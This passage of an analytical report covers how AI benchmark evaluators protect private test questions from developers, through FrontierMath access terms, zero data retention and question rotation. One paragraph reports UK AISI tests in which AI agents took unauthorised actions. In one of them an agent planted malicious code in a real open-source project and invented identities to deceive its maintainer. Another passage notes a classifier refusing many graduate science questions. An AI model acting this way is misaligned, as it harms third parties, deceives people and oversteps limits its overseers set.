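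However, Epoch weakened this protection by running the test. GPT-5 Pro was not yet available through an API when Epoch evaluated it, so Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It used the same method for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, and returned to the ChatGPT website for GPT-5.2 Pro after the API kept timing out. All 48 private questions therefore reached OpenAI's servers, including the 20 that OpenAI was not supposed to have. Epoch did not state in either announcement which privacy settings it had used. Nothing suggests that OpenAI collected the questions, but after these runs the 20 were "held-out" mainly in the sense that OpenAI had no right to them under its contract.

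### Scores on readable and held-out problems

If a developer has trained on the problems it can read, its models should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch has published this comparison for several OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro row counts a problem as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs, and some of the counts are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

| Model and tier | Problems OpenAI can read with solutions | Held-out problems |
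|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI did not have. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's scores that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had become better at these particular problems than at similar ones. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if it had trained on them. But Epoch found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant.

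The Tier 4 result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the held-out problems may be easier. If they are, access could have slightly raised the scores on the problems OpenAI can read and still left them below the held-out scores. Testing a model from a company without access, such as Gemini or Claude, would help to settle this. If it showed the same gap, the problems would probably explain it. Epoch's three announcements give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models, although Epoch had tested two competing models alongside GPT-5 Pro.

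### The corrected set and its saturation

OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models, according to Sina. Epoch then began its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the version released on 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

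In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so more than a third of the problems behind the earlier scores had been faulty. This makes the comparison in the table less reliable, particularly if the errors were unevenly split between the readable and held-out problems. The errors could also help to detect cheating, because a model that had memorised a wrong solution would tend to repeat it, while one that solved the problem properly would reach a different answer. OpenAI's tests exposed errors, which suggests that its models had not just memorised the answers.

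The audit may have exposed more of the set. A screening model probably needs the proposed solution to find a wrong answer. If Epoch included solutions in its prompts, it sent them to OpenAI through GPT-5.5 and to Anthropic through Claude, including solutions it was holding out from both companies. Checking a private test with a closed model creates the same exposure as using one for grading.

After the corrections, a company with no access to the problems held the highest score for a while, so a developer evidently did not need OpenAI's privileges to do well. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sina reports a slightly higher score for Claude Fable 5, 90.2%.

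In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was fairly close to his own.

Epoch published Astra's Tier 4 score without a separate figure for the held-out problems, but we can calculate a minimum. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 held-out ones, and the problem Astra missed was also held out, it solved 12 of the 13 that remained. Unless OpenAI has gained access to more problems since the corrections, its contractual access can't explain a score this high. Repeated testing had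 by then sent the held-out questions to OpenAI several times, but their solutions should still have been private.

Epoch has since worked on a test with no solutions to protect. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two. Since the questions are public and nobody knew the answers when Epoch set the test, a funder gains no advantage by reading them. But few subjects have so many unsolved questions with checkable answers, and a model's developer can still direct its research towards the listed conjectures.

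### Whether OpenAI misused its access

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained a model on FrontierMath. The released o3 scored poorly on a set that OpenAI could mostly read, and three later models did better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could not read than on those it could. These results make it very unlikely that OpenAI trained its models on the solutions in bulk.

They are much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI used the problems to guide its work. A team that tested every experimental model on FrontierMath might learn which training methods improve mathematical reasoning in general. Its models would then improve on both readable and held-out problems, so comparing the two scores would not reveal this use. McAleese's denial covers this kind of use, but only for o1 and o3. It is debatable whether this would count as misuse, because companies normally commission tests to improve their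 products, and the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, did not forbid it.

The clearest damage was to the benchmark's credibility. Sevilla acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's position as the only company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Confidence would have fallen even if OpenAI had never opened the files.

### Should developers pay for tests?

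The case for developer funding is that hard tests are expensive and few others may be willing to pay for them. FrontierMath became a popular measure of progress, and without OpenAI's money it might have been smaller or come out later. But OpenAI's funding did not have to include access to the solutions. UK AISI, for instance, funded Epoch's evaluation work. A company may well pay less for a test it can't read. If so, the evaluator has to decide whether a larger test is worth the loss of trust.

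Developers also know a lot about testing models. OpenAI contributed expertise to FrontierMath, and its tests helped reveal the errors. But OpenAI had been able to read most of the solutions for well over a year before Epoch corrected the errors. A developer has more reason to report errors that lower its own model's score than errors that raise it. Epoch's later audit was fairer because it covered every problem, regardless of which company's model had trouble with it.

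Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests, and so have a reason to protect them. This is a good argument for research, because a company that trained on its own test would lose a way to tell whether its new model had improved. But the company also wants impressive results at a product launch, and the staff who want an honest measurement may not be the ones who decide how to present the score.

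Exclusive access is also unfair to competitors. OpenAI could run FrontierMath on an unfinished model whenever it liked, whereas other developers depended on Epoch to test their models. Claude Fable 5's score suggests this access did not determine which developer ranked first. It could still have saved OpenAI time, and it gave competitors a reason to distrust the ranking.

A more general worry is that an evaluator will go easy on a company that pays it. Epoch's record on o3 is strong evidence against this, since it published a score far below its funder's headline claim. It also sells research to other organisations, including Google, so it does not depend on a single customer. But developers can also offer favours besides money, such as early access to models. An evaluator that wants to publish on launch day therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whoever paid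 for the questions. In June 2025 Epoch AI was undecided about testing models before release, because it feared that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. It later accepted early access to GPT-5.4.

Some contributors objected to helping a developer at all. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI is good for society, and it accepts projects that may speed up AI if their main purpose is to inform the public. That position is coherent, but it does not resolve the objection of a mathematician who disagrees and would have declined the work.

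### ARC Prize's rules for donors

ARC Prize also takes money from AI companies, but it does not sell them its test. Under its testing policy, donors get no privileged access to unpublished tasks and no special influence over how it designs or runs its tests. The foundation publicly names all its donors. It also accepts unconditional gifts of API credits and computing time from the companies it tests, and discloses them. These gifts are useful because the small nonprofit may spend up to $10,000 on a single run.

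ARC Prize board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models the foundation tests. This includes shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. Sponsors can't delay publication. The foundation publishes a score within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public.

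These rules would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. ARC Prize controls its tasks, outsiders can see who funds it, and no donor receives the answers. Enforcement is weaker because the foundation enforces the rules itself. Three academics review its policy and general approach but not each result, and its own board recommends what to do about violations. Disclosure rules also can't prevent a company from ending its donations after a bad score.

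### When a developer buys into an evaluator

Rules about donations don't cover a developer that buys part of an evaluator. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which sold training data and ranked models from Meta and its competitors on private test sets. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta.

Meta's stake in Scale creates a conflict that is harder to contain than the one over FrontierMath, although it is not evidence that Meta read Scale's test questions, and a shareholder has no automatic right to see them. OpenAI had rights over one set of problems, and Epoch could write a new set on different terms. An ownership stake affects every test the evaluator makes, as well as its budget and its managers' careers. ARC Prize's recusal rule would be hard to apply in such a company, since any employee with shares would have a financial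 tie to Meta. Having a separate organisation hold the private questions and publish the results would be a more practical safeguard.

### Terms that would have prevented the dispute

Epoch has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access, tell all contributors about funding in advance and name the funders when it releases a test. The FrontierMath contract would have needed these terms and a few others:

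- Epoch owns the problems and can license the same part of them to any developer on the same terms. Under the actual contract, it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them.
- Epoch may name OpenAI and describe its access from the first announcement, and it tells every mathematician before they start work. This would have addressed the main complaint of January 2025.
- Epoch chooses the held-out problems at random before OpenAI receives any of the set, and withholds the questions as well as the solutions. Random selection makes the two groups similar in difficulty, so a gap in scores is easier to interpret.
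- OpenAI agrees in writing not to train on the problems, use them to choose between versions of a model, or commission close copies.
- OpenAI does not advertise a score until Epoch has tested the same version of the model on the held-out problems. Each published score comes with the version of the test and the computing power used.

Epoch could enforce most of these terms itself, because they concern what it owns, discloses and hands over. It would have to trust OpenAI on how the company uses the problems internally. A written promise is still better than a verbal one, because an employee who reveals a breach can point to the exact wording and Epoch can rely on it in court. The held-out questions need one more protection, because the first test sends them to OpenAI anyway. Before running that test, Epoch would have to agree with OpenAI on how long the company may keep the prompts and who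 may read them.

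## Agreeing on data retention before a test

An evaluator who finds a developer's standard terms too loose can negotiate stricter ones before sending any questions. Evaluators usually ask for zero data retention (ZDR). ARC Prize Foundation requires a ZDR agreement from every company whose models it tests. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its newest models, and the foundation refused to send them its unpublished puzzles.

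### What zero data retention covers

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the developer's systems still receive the test, but once the model has answered, the developer should have no copy to read, train on or hand over to a court. Developers don't offer this to everyone. For example, OpenAI gives ZDR only to businesses it has approved, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

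The agreements usually have exceptions, including for legal orders, features that need storage, such as batches, and flagged content. The exception for flagged content matters most to evaluators because it can cover almost all of a dangerous-capability test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks. Those refusals came from a classifier that had flagged the questions. If an institute sent its 150 virology questions to the same model, its ZDR agreement might protect hardly any of them.

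The developer may also keep records about the questions. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises customers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. From such records, the developer could learn that a government institute sent 150 prompts on a certain day and that the biology filter stopped most of them. It couldn't use the records to teach a model the answers to the test.

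An evaluator can't check whether the developer has kept its promise, because the API returns the same answer whether or not the server saves a copy. The evaluator can look at the retention setting in its account, but has to trust that the developer's systems follow it. The developer may not know either, since a copy can survive in a backup or a debugging file that the people who signed the agreement had forgotten. ARC Prize Foundation works with developers to prevent such "unintended data persistence", but still expects some leakage over time.

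Some controls give the evaluator partial evidence. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and its reviewers can't alter the log. It also offers eligible organisations audit logs and lets them manage their own encryption keys. An evaluator with these controls could see who had opened its questions through the official route, but not whether someone had copied them another way. An independent auditor with access to the developer's storage could find out more, but would see only the systems that the developer pointed out.

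### Terms to ask for

The phrase "zero data retention" is too vague to protect a test by itself. The virology institute could ask for the following terms in writing.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Storage | The developer and its subcontractors keep no prompt, answer or uploaded file after the model responds, and this includes backups and debugging records |
| Human review | No employee reads a question without the institute's written consent |
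| Flagged content | A classifier's verdict does not extend storage or trigger human review |
| Training | The developer does not use the questions, the answers or close copies to train any model or filter, or to choose between versions of a model |
| Named staff | The developer lists the employees who know about the test, and none of them trains or selects models |
| Deletion notice | The developer confirms deletion in writing, with a date, and reports at once any mistake or legal order that leaves a copy |
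| Remedy | The developer pays to replace exposed questions, and the institute may withdraw its scores and say why |

The term on flagged content is probably the hardest to get, because the developer would have to ignore its own alerts. The developer could instead turn off its classifiers for the institute's account, which would also let the model answer the questions. UK AISI has tested models with the developer's cybersecurity safeguards off (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). With its classifiers off, the developer has less protection against misuse of the account and may want closer oversight in return.

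The term on training has to cover filters as well as models. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it promised not to use the data "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose", as quoted in a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. A safety filter is arguably not a new Claude model, and training one is a safety purpose, so the promise does not clearly rule out training a filter on test questions. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this with an evaluator's questions. A reader in the same thread objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The institute could address this by having the developer list every exception.

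A remedy is useful only if the institute discovers the breach, and a court might find it hard to put a price on a spoiled test. The cost of new questions is easier to calculate. Epoch AI paid $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem, so 150 replacements at that rate would cost $45,000 to $150,000, not including the cost of checking them. ARC Prize Foundation relies on its reputation instead. If it finds that someone has targeted its test sets, it may remove the results, announce the removal and bar the offender from future tests. This is a real threat to a company that wants to advertise a high score, but a weaker one in a dangerous-capability test, because the developer might be glad to have the result removed.

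The agreement must also cover the account that the evaluator's script uses. Anthropic sets retention separately for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, so a test run from the wrong workspace could leave copies despite a ZDR agreement elsewhere in the organisation. When customers had to allow data sharing to use Claude Fable 5, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommended using a dedicated project for that model and keeping all other work under zero retention (InfoQ, 2026). Administrators can also block every retention setting except "none" across an organisation and make exceptions for approved accounts. This rule would help an evaluator with several private tests, because otherwise one colleague who wants to try a new model could change the terms for all of them.

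### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and went only to approved partners. Every customer of either version, including those using it through a cloud company, had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Businesses with existing zero data retention (ZDR) contracts had to turn retention on or do without both versions. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them, according to Willing.

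The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. These tests use the foundation's semi-private sets, which are unpublished puzzles that it sends to developers' APIs. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Other evaluators tested Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, evaluated it for Anthropic before the launch and placed it first on its index. That index includes GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult academic questions that anyone can download, so retention exposed little on those tests. Retention was a greater risk for Vals AI, which uses proprietary questions as well as public ones, and for Epoch AI, which ran the mostly unpublished FrontierMath problems and measured 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder.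 It is unclear what retention terms either had.

Both decisions were reasonable. Anthropic had promised not to train its models on the data, so an evaluator who accepted the retention rule mainly risked a leak, a human review or a broken promise, and could publish a score while people were deciding whether to use the model. ARC Prize had more to lose from a stored copy because it tests many developers' models on the same semi-private puzzles, and a leak at one company would weaken comparisons with all the others. It also could hardly ask other developers for zero data retention if it waived the requirement for Anthropic.

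The evaluators who went ahead could not fully measure the model either. When a classifier flagged a question, the API refused it unless the evaluator had chosen to let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis used this fallback on about 8% of its tasks and published a score that combined both models' answers. Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

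On 12 June Anthropic withdrew both versions, citing a US government directive on export controls. Lutkus's *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with the retention rule still in force. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which the rule did not cover. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, so the foundation was still willing to send its puzzles to Anthropic under other terms.

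Anthropic changed its position on Fable in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, it promised a new monitoring system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offered ZDR to eligible customers until the system was ready. Commercial pressure seems to have mattered. OpenAI had kept ZDR for its business customers. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had predicted that Anthropic would change course once it saw the effect on revenue (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular and could cost it business if competitors did not follow.

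ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores for three versions:

| Model | Release date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The list gives neither the retention terms nor the date of each test. ARC Prize can't have tested Fable 5 on the June date, because it was refusing to at the time. Its policy requires ZDR from every provider, so it probably obtained ZDR or something close to it, and Anthropic's September offer is the most obvious way it could have done so. But some testing may have happened earlier. In July, ARC Prize quoted a score of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for "Fable-class" models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus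 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That score could have come from public puzzles, which need no protection.

### Whether outside evaluators qualify for the exemption

Anthropic now applies the 30-day rule to its Covered Models, which it considers much more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. As of 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models.

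Eligible customers can temporarily use the three Fable models with zero data retention "for their own internal business applications". AWS says this option lasts until 31 December 2026 on Amazon's platforms. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts organisations it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form.

Anthropic does not say whether outside evaluators qualify for the exemption, which it designed for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data. A government institute with classified biology questions fits that description, but testing a model to publish a score or advise a government may not count as an internal business application. ARC Prize's later scores suggest that at least one evaluator found acceptable terms, though it may have negotiated them separately. An evaluator should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing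 that the exemption covers its test, because a test that falls outside the permitted use might lose the protection.

A more serious gap for dangerous-capability tests is that the exemption doesn't mention the Mythos models. Mythos is more useful to test than Fable, which redirects many biology questions to other models, but customers have no published way to use Mythos with ZDR. According to Willing's headline, Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for Mythos as well, but Anthropic's own list of eligible models does not support that.

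Anthropic's safety classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with the exemption, and the company may withdraw it, "including in response to misuse". A test of the safeguards can look like misuse, so the evaluator should tell Anthropic about it in advance, without revealing the questions, to keep an automated system from ending the exemption partway through the test.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would work

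Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is meant to let Anthropic monitor prompts without holding them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company developed with more than 100 customers, many of them banks and other regulated businesses. If the virology institute used it with every option turned on, a question would take this path:

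1. The institute sends the question, and the model answers it on the developer's or cloud company's servers as usual.
2. A copy of the exchange goes into the institute's own cloud storage, under encryption keys and access rules that the institute controls.
3. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords.
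4. If they find something, they alert the institute, and its own staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the exchange.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. An evaluator would need all three, because without fully automated review Anthropic's reviewers might still read the flagged questions. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage. A phased rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026.

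This would be much better for an evaluator than the June rule. The questions most likely to set off an alarm would stay in the institute's storage, and the institute's biologists, who wrote the questions, would review the alarms. The institute would also have a complete record of the test, which it might want anyway.

However, EFS would not hide the test from Anthropic's systems. The model has to process readable text, and so does the software that looks for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that hiding data from employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. The article also notes that Anthropic had released few technical details and no independent audit. An evaluator would need to know where the scanning software runs, what it sends back to Anthropic and whether it keeps anything between scans. Anthropic would learn something about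 the test even from a summary such as "repeated questions on growing a particular virus".

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It would scan data either on the customer's servers or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that OpenAI says its staff do not have. The system would report only a label for the type of activity, which might reveal less about a test than a longer alert would, but OpenAI had not published an independent audit either. Neither company has said whether a court could order a customer to produce logs in a lawsuit against the developer.

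### Why developers want logs

Developers have good reasons to retain the prompts users send to their most capable models. A single request often looks harmless, and a classifier can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests, which is impossible if the developer deletes every prompt immediately. Anthropic gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which an attacker can divide the work into ordinary-looking tasks. Developers may also need past prompts to detect stolen accounts, because a change from an account's usual behaviour may be the only sign of the theft.

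This argument is persuasive for anonymous customers but weaker for an institute that the developer has already vetted. Anthropic's decisions support this distinction. In September it began giving eligible customers ZDR before EFS was ready, so it evidently accepted a period with less monitoring for organisations it trusted. Passwords can still be stolen from a trusted institute, but the institute can reduce this risk by using a separate account for the test, limiting which computers can connect and closing the account afterwards.

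An incident at UK AISI shows why developers also want to know that evaluators stay within agreed limits. In cybersecurity tests before September 2026, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the developer's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Ticong, a person rejected the code and investigators found no harm outside the test.

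AISI found and reported the actions, so in this case the evaluator's own records were enough. A developer could still reasonably conclude that it should watch such tests itself, since its model might damage someone else's systems and a less careful evaluator might not notice or report it.

The two sides could settle this by having the evaluator store every prompt and response for an agreed period and report any incident within a fixed number of days. The developer, or an investigator whom both sides accept, could then see the transcripts of the runs that went wrong. This would expose a few tasks after an incident instead of all of them in every test. The developer would have even less reason to watch a virology test in which the model only answers questions, because without tools the model can't act on anything outside the conversation.

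As Bucknall and colleagues argue, fuller access to the model would bring much of the benefit of a developer's help with the test. An evaluator can also get some of that help by sharing part of its method. ARC Prize publishes the program that runs its tests and the settings for each model, but keeps the puzzles private. A developer can then spot a wrong setting or a time limit that cuts off its model's answers. The virology institute could likewise share a few practice questions that it never scores.

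This works less well for an evaluator such as UK AISI, which keeps details of its methods confidential. An evaluator testing whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure might safely reveal the time limit and available tools, but not the list of mistakes that lose points.

### How far evaluators can insist

In most cases an evaluator can only ask for these terms and decline to run the test if the developer refuses. ARC Prize had some leverage because developers like to quote its scores. But the customers who objected to Anthropic's rule included some of the largest companies in the United States, and their complaints probably did more to change the rule than ARC Prize's refusal to test. An evaluator who needs better terms may therefore have most success asking for the ones a developer already gives to large customers such as banks.

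The European Union has gone slightly further than voluntary contracts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its section on monitoring models after release, companies that sign the Code agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without express permission. They may still store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and reduce serious risks from the model. An evaluator can cite the Code when asking for a ban on training, but would still have to negotiate deletion.

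Developers can also refuse access to a government body. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which caused concern within the British government. Ticong notes that AISI had previously received models at several stages of development, and that its findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic.

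Neither side has explained the decision. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let AISI test it. The report does not mention a disagreement over data retention or the secrecy of AISI's tests, so it is not evidence that an evaluator lost access by asking for privacy. It does show that a developer can withhold a model even from an institute it has worked closely with. An evaluator in that position has little power to demand that the developer delete its prompts.

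## Limiting how many questions each test run exposes

An evaluator who can't make a developer delete the test questions can still decide how many to send. Questions that stay on the evaluator's computers are safe whatever the developer does with the others. But a shorter test gives a less precise score, and changing the questions from one test to the next makes models harder to compare.

### ARC Prize's three sets

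The ARC Prize Foundation sorts its puzzles by who may see them. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, a solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid. The puzzle counts below come from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study of open models on this test.

| Set | Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see them | Use |
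|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | Everyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers receive them | Scores for closed models; provisional scores during competitions |
| Private | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Final competition scores |

The foundation runs the private set only on computers without internet access. Competition entrants submit a complete program, which gets 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve the hidden puzzles. A program that relied on a closed model would have to call the developer's API, which is impossible on those computers. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the private set as "theoretically free of leakage". However, this also means the foundation can't use the private set to test the closed models that most people want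 to compare.

The semi-private puzzles may leak slowly even under zero data retention, so the foundation also restricts which companies receive them. It chooses which models to test, and a company that sells API access to its model must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify. The foundation says it set this threshold because such companies are under commercial pressure to build models that do more than pass a benchmark, but the threshold also keeps the puzzles away from many smaller firms.

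Each score comes from a single run. This probably does more to save money than to keep the puzzles secret, because a developer that has received the 120 puzzles once learns little from receiving them again. The foundation often repeats a test anyway at different reasoning levels, which control how long a model reasons before answering. The main risk of a repeat is that the developer gets another chance to keep a copy by mistake.

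The foundation releases a new version of the test about once a year, with puzzles that no developer has received. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on it. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had come close to a perfect score. A test with scores that high needs replacing whether or not its puzzles have leaked.

New puzzles in an old style give limited protection, because a developer can train for the style without seeing the private set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, describes how a model can invent puzzles, solve them, discard any solutions that fail a program's check, and train on its reasoning for the rest. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles.

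The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but that material could all have been public. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say they can't tell whether such training was deliberate or how much it helped. The foundation has concluded that private puzzles must differ in kind from the published ones.

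### Reserve, first-contact and single-use questions

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, withholds some of its questions from every model. Its AILuminate test measures how models respond to hazardous requests, and the first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and these became a public practice test and a hidden official one. AILuminate also has a reserve set, which Trask and colleagues define as prompts that no model has ever processed. They took the questions for their enclave test from this set. No developer can have received a reserve prompt through an API, although the people who wrote it could still leak it.

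MLCommons plans to move reserve prompts into the test as old ones become less informative. Its *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) lists the signs it will look for, such as a prompt that no longer separates safer models from less safe ones, or one that nearly every model passes. After each change, MLCommons will check that the test still covers every hazard and a range of difficulties. This should keep the test useful as models improve, but it is a slow defence against leaks. By the time a leaked prompt stops separating models, it has already distorted some scores. A prompt can also stop separating models because they have become safer, so this sign alone doesn't reveal a leak. An evaluator worried about leaks should also retire prompts after a fixed number of tests.

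Scale AI has a stricter rule for its private leaderboards. By default, a model qualifies only if none of its developer's models has been tested on the prompts before (*Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). The rule covers all of a developer's models because the developer might later train any of them on prompts from its API logs. Scale makes exceptions for major launches if it thinks the risk is low, and promised to grey out those scores and note the risk.

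A first-contact score is about as trustworthy as a score from an API test can be, and developers can all get the same questions. But if Scale tests a company's weak model in January, it needs new prompts to test a strong one in June. It also has to count every way a company might have received the prompts. For instance, if Scale used an OpenAI model to grade a competitor's answers, that should count as OpenAI's first contact.

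It is hard to tell how strictly Scale now applies this rule. An October 2026 copy of Scale Labs, its leaderboard site, still includes it, but the finance leaderboard lists two Meta models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.3. Scale may have tested them in the same round, changed the prompts in between, or used prompts that were already public. Scale doesn't explain this on the site's front page. A label explaining it would be especially useful because Meta owns 49% of Scale.

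The most cautious approach is to use each question only once. If the developer keeps a question that won't be used again, it can't directly raise a later score, so the evaluator depends much less on the developer's promise to delete it. If the question is harmless, the evaluator can publish it after the test and let outsiders check its quality. The obstacle is cost, since four tests a year with 100 new questions each would cost $120,000 to $400,000 a year at the rates Epoch AI paid for FrontierMath.

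Single use has another disadvantage for hazardous questions, because each new batch puts more dangerous text on the developer's servers. Resending an old batch gives the developer no new text. A virology institute's two reasons for secrecy therefore conflict, since the fresh questions that keep its scores valid also expose more hazardous material.

Generating variants of a question takes less work than writing new questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks that build new questions and answers from templates for every test. This helps when a developer may log the prompts. A chemistry template might keep the reaction but change the quantities, so that an answer memorised from the last test would be wrong.

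However, a developer that has seen a few variants can practise the method they share. Anyone can already do this with ARC's 400 original training puzzles, because a program called Re-ARC generates unlimited new examples of each. Variants may also differ in difficulty, or in how likely a model is to refuse them. Templates therefore work best in subjects like arithmetic, where the evaluator can check that changing the details doesn't change the difficulty.

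### A bank of 600 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 600 questions, each marked right or wrong, and a developer releases a new model every three months. The score on any sample of questions depends partly on luck, since the model may happen to get easy ones. The standard error measures the typical size of this effect. For a model that can answer a share p of such questions, the standard error on n randomly chosen ones is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 50% score:

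- With all 600 questions, it is √(0.25/600) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points.
- With 100 questions, it is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

If the evaluator sends all 600 questions, a score of 50% means the model's true ability probably lies between 46% and 54%. But the developer will have received the whole bank before it finishes its next model. If the evaluator sends 100 unused questions per release, the bank lasts six releases, or 18 months, but the range for the same score widens to about 40% to 60%.

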